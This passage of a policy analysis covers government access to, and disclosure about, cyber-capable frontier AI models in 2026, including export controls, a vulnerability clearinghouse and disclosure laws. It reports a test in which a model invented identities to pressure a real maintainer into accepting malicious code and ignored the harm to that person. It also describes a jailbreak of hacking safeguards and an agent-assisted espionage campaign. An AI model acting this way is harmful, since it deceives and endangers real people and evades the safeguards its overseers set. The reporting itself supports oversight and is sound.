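A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers. In late November an intruder got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The article doesn't connect the breach to Gold Eagle, and VINCE is at Carnegie Mellon, but companies may still think of the breach when the Treasury asks for their vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by deleting exploit code once the maintainer has it and giving operators only the details they need to protect themselves.

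### Older channels and the 2015 law

Many sectors already have an information sharing and analysis centre, an industry body through which companies such as banks or electric utilities warn one another about attacks. These centres know their members' equipment far better than a national clearinghouse could. A centre for the water sector could tell Gold Eagle that a certain controller is common in small plants, then explain the repair to the people who run them. Such arrangements also depend on government, and Stamos said the administration had frozen many of CISA's partnerships with infrastructure operators and ended an important mechanism for working with them. Consumer Finance Monitor noted that the White House's announcement did not explain how Gold Eagle would work with existing sharing organisations.

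The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. It also exempts what they share with the federal government from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege. A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems discloses evidence that a customer or regulator could use against it, so its lawyers will want to know that these protections apply.

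Congress let the cyber information-sharing law lapse during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the law through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

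Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle depended on the law and that the administration had made this clear. If so, the administration launched the programme 11 weeks before its legal support was due to expire. The legal protection may also be narrower than companies expect. K&L Gates warned them not to assume that sending a report through a university's platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. The people who find flaws have even less protection, because the Justice Department's promise not to prosecute good-faith researchers is only a policy and doesn't stop a company from suing them.

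### What a coordinator can learn from two lists

A coordinator that receives reports from several companies can use the overlap between the reports to estimate how many flaws none of the companies has reported. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose two scanners examine the same software. The first reports 40 real flaws and the second reports 30, with 12 on both lists. The second scanner therefore found 12 of the first scanner's 40, or 30 per cent. If it found 30 per cent of all the flaws in the software, and that came to 30, there must be about 100. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ flaws and share m, the estimated total is

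N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither scanner reported. Someone who saw only the first list could not make this estimate. Knowing both companies' totals would not be enough either, because the calculation depends on knowing which flaws appear on both lists.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 matches. Chapman's estimator, a standard correction for small samples, gives a total of about 97 flaws, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 65 to 129, which would leave between 7 and 71 unreported. An official could reasonably order another scan on that evidence, but shouldn't announce that 42 flaws remain.

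The method also assumes that the second scanner is no more likely to find a flaw the first one found than a flaw it missed. Two companies using the same model would probably break this assumption, because they would tend to find and miss the same flaws. Suppose the software has 100 flaws but the model can find only 50 of them. If one company finds 40 of those 50 and the other finds 30, they should have about 24 in common.

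| | Independent scanners | Two scanners using the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Real number of flaws | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws on both lists | 12 | 24 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 50 |
| Different flaws reported | 58 | 46 |
| Estimated unreported flaws | 42 | 4 |
| Actual unreported flaws | 42 | 54 |

The second coordinator would think it had nearly finished when more than half the flaws were still unreported. It would notice the problem only if it knew which model produced each list. A third list from a different company's model, or from human testers, would help.

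Gold Eagle aims to reduce duplicate scanning, which could cause the opposite error. If it gave each scanner a different part of the code, the lists would hardly overlap and the formula would give far too high a total, or none at all if there were no matches. The clearinghouse would do better to have at least two different models scan the same small sample of important software, and to divide up the rest.

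It would also have to recognise the same flaw in two differently worded reports, because each missed match makes the estimate too high. This is hard even within one company. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its count of reported flaws in November after discovering that many duplicated its other findings. Anthropic's public ledger gives each flaw a hash, a code computed from the details, so that outsiders can later check that the company hasn't changed them. The hashes also cover Anthropic's own wording and reference numbers, so another company's report of the same flaw would produce a different hash. To match flaws across companies, a coordinator would therefore need to see the reports themselves, or at least the location and type of each flaw.

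## Getting information from a developer in another country

Most governments host no leading AI developer, so they depend on foreign companies, and those companies' governments, for information about cyber-capable models. The company decides what to tell them and whether they may test its model, and its own government can forbid it to share information or allow testing. In July 2026, the European Commission's action plan on AI and cybersecurity described access to leading models as subject to "provider-specific and often non-European decisions", according to The Record.

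Few countries can avoid depending on developers in other countries for information about cyber-capable models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced models, according to figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey.

### How foreign access ended in June

Until June, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States known to have access to Mythos. Anthropic's expansion of access on 2 June included Canada, Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, among other countries, according to Financial News. On 12 June, the US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every user.

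Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, but an ENISA official confirmed soon afterwards that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the two sides were still negotiating, partly over how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model. ENISA therefore lost an offer of access, not access itself. Reports that it had received the model in June were premature, as were later reports that the order had cut it off.

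*South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, and the three Korean companies in the programme had received access to Mythos, but none had yet used it in practice. Two weeks before the US export-control order, the government had announced an emergency system, centred on its National Security Office, for quickly sharing information about AI-related vulnerabilities. After the order, the science ministry said it was verifying the facts. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, argued that the country needed its own capabilities for emergencies.

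Japan's government began widening its contacts with OpenAI and Google, according to a Nikkei report cited by Asia Business Daily. These contacts would help if the US government had a dispute with Anthropic alone. But OpenAI and Google are also American companies, and OpenAI soon limited GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, the older model. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two American companies that confirmed this, the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. The order named only the newer models, so KISA may have kept access to the preview too, but Park's report doesn't distinguish between versions.

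### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let American organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use a model that was unavailable to a French government agency. Lutnick wrote that his department had assessed "diversion risks", and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

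He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report any malicious activity to the government. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The reporting condition matters to other governments because nobody has announced a similar promise to them. If an intruder used a Korean company's account to plan an attack, Anthropic would have to tell Washington, but Seoul might have to wait to hear from Washington or the company. The deal that reopened foreign access also gave the United States better information than its allies have about how foreign customers use the model.

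Foreign organisations did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the formal controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. The model remained open only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model, for defensive use only and without the newer version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA had waited up to 72 days after the controls ended. During that time, Anthropic was clearing the model's wider release with the US government and still settling terms with the Europeans, so outsiders can't tell which caused more of the delay.

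OpenAI was much quicker than Anthropic. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its 3 September release, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted. But Anthropic had never released Mythos generally, so the two companies were making different decisions. Japan and South Korea do not appear to have said publicly when their organisations regained access.

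### Five routes to information

A government seeking information from a foreign developer can build its own testing institute, rely on intelligence partners, regulate the developer's sales in its market, bargain alongside other countries, or use models it can run itself. Each route gives officials a different part of what they need to know.

| Route | Information it yields | What it mostly leaves out | What could interrupt it |
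|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute (UK) | What a model can do; some incidents | Who has access and how customers use it | The developer withholds a version, or its government bars foreign testers |
| Intelligence sharing (Five Eyes) | Warnings about capabilities; perhaps incidents and vulnerabilities, in secret | Access lists and customer use, unless a partner has them and shares them | A partner decides not to share |
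| Market regulation (EU) | What a model can do; serious incidents | Most individual vulnerabilities | The developer keeps a model off the market, or its government forbids disclosure |
| Joint bargaining (middle powers) | None so far; could secure any of the five kinds | Whatever the final agreement omits | Members make separate deals with Washington |
| Domestic or open-weight models | What that model can do; vulnerabilities from the government's own scans | Everything about other developers' closed models | Shortages of chips or power, or limits on new releases |

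The British institute has produced the most detailed public information. On 23 October, it and Anthropic published a review of a July cyber test in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The institute found that Mythos 5 often continued even when it had information that its target was a real person with no part in the test.

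An official could use those findings to decide how tightly to isolate such a model. But UK AISI still needs the developer's cooperation, and an insider told Techzine that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 by September. It needs the US government's permission too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that restrictions on foreign access also affect the safety institutes of American allies. A smaller country might struggle to copy UK AISI's approach, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of evaluation and skilled staff at tens of millions of dollars a year.

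Intelligence agencies can share what they learn without the developer's agreement. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June, ten days after the export order, the heads of six of its cyber agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They warned that AI models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported equipment, restrict access and rehearse for incidents, and conceded that none of this advice was new.

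The statement contains no test results, named models, access lists or specific flaws. It was a public appeal to company boards, so it is weak evidence of what the agencies share with one another in private, which may be much more. It does show that being an ally did not guarantee access to the models, because four of the six signatories led agencies in countries that the order treated as foreign. Australia, another member, learned of the Medicare breach from an email OpenAI sent to a public inbox. A partner that receives secret intelligence normally needs the originating agency's permission to pass it on, so the intelligence is hard to use in a warning to a water company.

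The EU can make demands because developers want to sell there. The Commission had said it would use its powers under the AI Act, enforceable from 2 August, to get Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got access 39 days after that date. The threat may have helped, but the American controls had also ended by then, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure led to the agreement. In mid-June, a demand from the Commission would have achieved little because Anthropic could not have complied without an American licence.

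The Commission's July plan at least prepares for another withdrawal. By the end of 2026, the Commission is to produce a "blueprint" for access to cyber-capable models, with contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government cuts off access. It will also consider buying access jointly with member states, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The plan has no legal force of its own. A joint contract with Anthropic could give European agencies notice periods and a right to incident reports, but it would not bind the US Commerce Department.

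### Bargaining together

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading developer, should cooperate. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's June expansion, argued that earlier cyber crises showed such countries are stronger when they work together. After the controls were lifted, Chatham House called American policy volatile and urged governments to use a UN meeting on AI that month as a basis for regional and middle-power cooperation. It also warned that a "trusted partners" scheme under discussion at the G7 would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

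By October the idea had some official support. Twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called the statement promising but "just a call to action", and noted that Britain had not signed. Britain has less to gain from a coalition that negotiates access, because its institute already has some access, but it could contribute testing experience that most signatories lack. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reported that EU ministers again called for an international agreement at a meeting around 1 December, and that Hungary had proposed placing independent evaluators in AI laboratories.

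None of this has yet produced a test result or an incident report. The coalition is also easy to divide. Chatham House observed that the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships, and one signatory, the United Arab Emirates, already has one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a vast AI computing campus. A government with its own deal has less reason to risk it for the other members. The members would probably find it easier to start with something that needs no American consent, such as pooling the incident reports each receives from developers.

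### Models a government can run itself

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Nobody can switch off a copy that a government has downloaded. Officials can test it as often as they like and use it to look for flaws in their own systems without telling a foreign company which systems they are checking. But they can't get a list of who has access to the model, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded it.

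The best open models are also weaker at hacking than the best closed ones. In July the British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed the 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. On a test of writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in a web browser component, it scored 32 per cent but never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. A defender could still use such a model to sort alerts or review code, but might miss flaws that an attacker with a better model would find.

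Moonshot's model is also expensive to run. The company recommends at least 64 specialised chips, which most countries have to import. Euronews (2026) reported that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, told colleagues that Europe depends on others more for infrastructure than for models. The United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a hosted service.

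Building a leading model at home would be far harder. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. They argue that a determined country can always build a model as good as last year's, but may face attackers using newer ones.

### Guaranteed access for allied defenders

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate for access and keep a fallback. They argue that defenders will need the strongest models because attackers already use them. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The events of June 2026 showed that the United States could take such models away from allied defenders within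 days, usually leaving them no contractual remedy.

The paper proposes that the United States publish its criteria for restricting models and encourage developers to set up schemes that preserve or prioritise access for national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries when general access ends. The paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed. It acknowledges that it generalises from one episode and that nobody has independently verified the success of the 2025 campaign.

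American officials worry that wider access would give hostile intelligence services more ways to reach the model, as their suspicions about SK Telecom showed. The size of that risk depends heavily on who gets the guarantee. If one organisation in a hundred let an outsider use its account each year (an invented rate), 200 organisations would produce two such cases a year on average. Adding 20 allied cyber agencies would raise the average to 2.2, and adding 500 infrastructure operators as well would raise it to 7.2.

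Concern about leaks is a weak argument against giving the agencies access, provided they are about as secure as existing customers, but a much stronger argument against giving every operator access. Operators could get most of the benefit without their own accounts, either by having their national agency scan their systems or by using one of the security products that run Mythos in the background.

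Nationality is a poor guide to which organisations will leak. The unauthorised use reported in April allegedly came through one of Anthropic's vendors, and the Chinese group in 2025 used ordinary commercial accounts. Officials reasonably worry that the findings could leak even if the model doesn't. ENISA serves 27 member states, and an unpatched flaw it shared with all of them would be hard to keep secret. The United States could reasonably ask for limits on such sharing until a patch was available.

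The paper also advises organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different "producer" countries, which in practice means one American and one Chinese. This conflicts with these worries, because an allied agency that followed the advice for its most sensitive work could fail an American review for ties to China. A second American supplier and a locally run open-weight model would be safer choices for anyone hoping to keep access to Mythos.

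An agency with guaranteed access could test the model and find vulnerabilities, but it wouldn't learn who else had access, how they used the model or what had gone wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski separately recommend reporting rules for AI-enabled attacks. An ally negotiating with Washington for access could also ask for a copy of any report that Anthropic makes about misuse affecting the ally's country.

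The paper's historical example suggests that even a signed guarantee might not hold in a crisis. Europe built its Galileo navigation satellites because the United States could deny it GPS, despite their decades of alliance. In his letters, Lutnick reserves a similar power over Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to rehearse switching their critical work to a model they host themselves, so that their defenders would still have a tool, though a weaker one, if access were withdrawn again.

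## Choosing between voluntary, contractual and compulsory disclosure

American officials have an advantage over foreign ones because Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to American law. But federal law rarely requires developers to tell the government about a cyber-capable model. In 2026 the administration mostly asked developers to volunteer information, and when it lost patience with Anthropic, it used export controls. It could also have required disclosure in the contracts under which agencies buy AI, or asked Congress for a statute like those in California and the European Union.

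| Instrument | Who is bound | What they must tell, and to whom | How officials or others check | What happens on refusal | Current access list required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 framework (voluntary) | Developers that opt in | Access to the model for up to 30 days, to the government | Government tests | No penalty in the order | No, though officials help choose the first partners |
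| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Audit reports, to a committee of the company's own board | External auditor | No formal penalty | No |
| Purchasing terms | Companies that sell to the government | Whatever the contract specifies, to the buyer | Whatever the contract allows | Loss of the contract, possibly exclusion from others | Only if the contract includes it |
| Executive Order 14110 rule (2023, revoked) | Developers of the largest models | Training plans, custody of the model's weights and safety-test results, to the Commerce Department | Mainly the developer's own reports | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | No |
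| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Safety policies and model reports, to the public; incidents and internal-use risks, to the state | State attorney general; protected whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| EU, AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Technical documents and anything else needed to assess compliance, to the Commission | The Commission can test the model | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not routinely, but the Commission could ask for one |
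| Export-control order of 12 June | Anthropic | Licence applications for foreign users, to the Commerce Department | Review of each application | Criminal and civil penalties | No, only the foreign users it applies for |

None of these instruments routinely gives officials an up-to-date list of who has access to a model, so a dispute like the one over Anthropic's delay in providing names could happen again under any of them.

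### What Executive Order 14409 offers

The White House issued the order on 2 June 2026. Under section 3(b), the government can have access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners", rather than to the public. Some partners had Mythos Preview for several weeks before its launch on 7 April, so a full 30 days of government access would have started by about mid-February. In return, the government has to accept appropriate limits on how it uses the model, whom it tells and which staff have access.

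The developer can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". Officials who help to choose the partners will know their names, whereas in the spring they did not know the names of 50 of Anthropic's customers. But the order does not require the developer to report partners that join later, or to identify each partner's contractors and individual users. The order also contains no criteria for selecting partners, as A&O Shearman's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out, so a hospital that wanted to be chosen would not know what to put in its application.

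Section 3(c) bars using section 3 to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence for an AI model under export-control law ten days later without contradicting the order's text. Under section 5, the order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not have sued the government for acting against the order's intent.

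The wording reflects a dispute inside the administration. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group, the president was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Some in the industry had wanted to cut that draft's 90-day window to 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to the vice-president, thought the final order was otherwise much the same. He also thought the industry still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. A&O Shearman expected that developers might feel they had to take part to avoid reputational damage and national security scrutiny.

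### The framework completed in August

The White House has kept the framework from the public. Agencies finished it by their 60-day deadline, according to an official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the administration would not say when companies would start using it. Officials also had not disclosed how they would share test results, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), which cites Reuters.

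OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report relayed by Campus Technology. They asked to continue A/B testing (trying different versions of a model and comparing the results) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The framework reportedly covers only proprietary models. That makes practical sense for selecting partners, since nobody can choose who downloads an open model, but officials will need another way to test open models as they get better at hacking.

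More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because officials previewed the framework with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source ones. This is a good argument, because a small developer can't decide whether to volunteer for a process it hasn't read, while three of its biggest competitors helped edit the draft. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the framework asks for a current access list, which would fill the gap in the order.

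### The reporting rule that Washington revoked

The United States briefly had a compulsory rule. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), or Executive Order 14110, used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make the Commerce Department collect information from developers of powerful "dual-use" models. The definition covered models that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, even if the developer had added safeguards.

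Section 4.2 required these companies to provide ongoing reports on their current and planned training, how they protected it, who owned and held the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the reports had to include any results on the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits. The requirement applied provisionally to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

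If the 2023 rule had survived and Mythos Preview was above its threshold, Anthropic would have had to tell the Commerce Department about the planned training and later about the hacking results. The department would have received the company's own results but not necessarily access to the model itself, which the 2026 framework does offer. The 2023 rule was the better way to find out that a dangerous model existed, because it did not depend on the developer volunteering a briefing or asking to be assessed.

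It would not have helped identify the customers using AI companies' models. Its closest provision was a separate instruction to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained large models capable of malicious cyber activity. Those rules would have identified some people who trained models on rented computers, but not people who used models built by others.

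### The June export-control directive

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the president signed the new order. The two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 was for vetted users, while Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

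Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the weakness, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies had contacted senior officials by Friday morning. The government thus learned about the weakness through a chance remark, although Amazon had already told Anthropic, which could fix it.

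Officials first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director took part, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe further. The Decoder reports instead that the 90-minute deadline came with the formal order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models by 10 p.m.

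Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners either model without a licence. He gave no reason but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. Checking nationality at sign-up might not have been enough, since foreign staff could also reach the models through tools that their employers had built on them, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes. The law firm calls the restriction the first known American export control on a particular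 frontier model.

The letter was poorly suited to dealing with the jailbreak, because it left Americans free to use Fable 5 and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. It would have better suited the other reported worry, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Officials got the complete withdrawal they had been asking for only because Anthropic had no way to comply more narrowly.

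Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. An administration official replied, in effect, that Anthropic had known its safeguards could fail and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the safeguards could fail, saying that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

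### Whether Anthropic had honoured the order

Officials also claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline*. The order's text gives this claim little support. The framework was not due until 1 August, so Anthropic had no process to follow on 9 June, and the order would have made that process voluntary anyway. The order was also only seven days old, so the company could not have given 30 days' notice under it without delaying the release.

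Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and UK AISI in the weeks before launch, and that the US government had explicitly approved the release. No official quoted in these reports denies the testing. If someone there did approve the release, the officials who objected on 11 June either did not know or changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

The officials' complaint makes more sense as a complaint about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the Amazon report was "not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. An official who has just read about a dangerous model might reasonably expect its maker to pause for a few days while both sides examine the evidence. But the order did not include a request to pause, so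 the company had no written expectation to comply with.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" on the risks. Many of those organisations belonged to Project Glasswing, according to a source cited in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). It was not clear at the time what safeguards Anthropic had added. The list of approved organisations gave the government its own record for the first time, but it did not show who was using Mythos 5.

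The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that when the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic promised to let the government test models that advanced capabilities in sensitive areas before their release, to share jailbreaks and patterns of abuse quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for the work. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* argues that such a scale would help companies and governments communicate risk consistently. A shared scale might have prevented much of the June dispute, in which one side saw a national security threat and the other routine debugging.

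### Voluntary disclosure with a threat behind it

Because of the threat, the government obtained promises of early access and faster reporting in 18 days that go beyond anything in the order, and OpenAI shared the details of its GPT-5.6 partners with the authorities before the end of the month. A developer deciding today whether to tell officials about a customer who might worry them has good reason to do it early.

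Even so, export controls are a poor way to enforce disclosure. They are too severe for most failures to disclose, so a developer may guess that officials won't use them over a late list or a missing test result. When officials did use them, the controls cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and for 14 days took Mythos 5 away from the American defenders it was meant to help. A fine for each day a name was missing would have been a more credible threat and caused less disruption.

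The episode may also discourage people from reporting the problems they find. Amazon reported a weakness, and its business partner lost its newest products within two days. Another company that finds a jailbreak in a model it sells or invests in will have to consider whether telling officials could have the same result. Developers may report more, to avoid an unpleasant surprise, or they may put less in writing. Anthropic has promised to report more, but nobody outside the company can yet check how well it is keeping that promise.

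Anthropic was also unusually vulnerable to government pressure. It had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and Bove (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that an open quarrel with the administration could have interfered with the listing. A privately held company with no plans to list, or one that released its weights, might have conceded less. Even under this pressure, Anthropic did not publicly commit to keeping officials supplied with a current access list.

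### What purchasing terms could add

A government can put a disclosure duty in a contract without passing a law. An agency buying access to a model could require the developer to report incidents within a fixed time, or to update a list of other organisations with the same access. The duty would bind only companies that want the government's business, and would probably cover only the products they sell to it. But if a developer broke the duty, the agency could sue or cancel the contract.

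The administration considered a similar measure in the spring, when Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. The June order contains no such requirement. In October the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, announced an agreement with Anthropic. The terms reported in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* concern prices, billing and who can buy. Agencies get a 40 per cent discount, which Anthropic estimates could save $1 billion. If the discount accounts for all of that, it implies about $2.5 billion of use at the normal price, enough to give the government a strong position in negotiating terms.

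Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of what can happen to a company that refuses the government, though the dispute was about limits on military use of its model, not disclosure. In March the Pentagon excluded the company's products from its supply chain under two laws. A California court struck down one exclusion in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court held that the Pentagon needed to show only a reasonable concern that the product might fail it, not malicious intent. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

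Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models are exposed too. A developer that rejects a purchasing term may therefore worry about losing much more than the contract. This gives the government more leverage through contracts than it first appears to have, but it raises the same problem as export controls, because the punishment can be far larger than the disagreement. The government's leverage also has limits. CISA wanted Mythos for two months before getting it, and an agency in that position is unlikely to hold out for a better reporting clause.

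### Statutory duties in Europe and the states

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines. It can demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they are complying. It has now issued its first binding request. In each such request, the Commission has to explain the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A developer that ignores the request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

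If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself and, as a last resort, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Officials therefore have several steps between a polite request and a ban. Lutnick did not have these intermediate steps on 12 June, or at least did not use them.

The standard documents describe a model's capabilities, acceptable uses and methods of distribution, but don't name its customers. The Commission could still ask for a list of who has access if it needed one to judge whether a developer was protecting a dangerous model properly. The list would be current only on the day the developer answered, so the Commission would have to ask again or make regular updates part of a settlement.

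California's law relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also send summaries to the state of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are useful for cyber-capable models, which a company may run for months before any customer sees them. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, but the law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers do not have to disclose their customers' names.

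An Illinois law uses audits. An auditor can compare a developer's claims with its records, which an office that only receives reports can't do. Audits could suit access lists well, since an auditor could confirm that a list was complete without the state holding the names. But an audit covers a period that has already ended, and a customer can join a restricted-access programme and do harm long before the next audit.

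### The September accord

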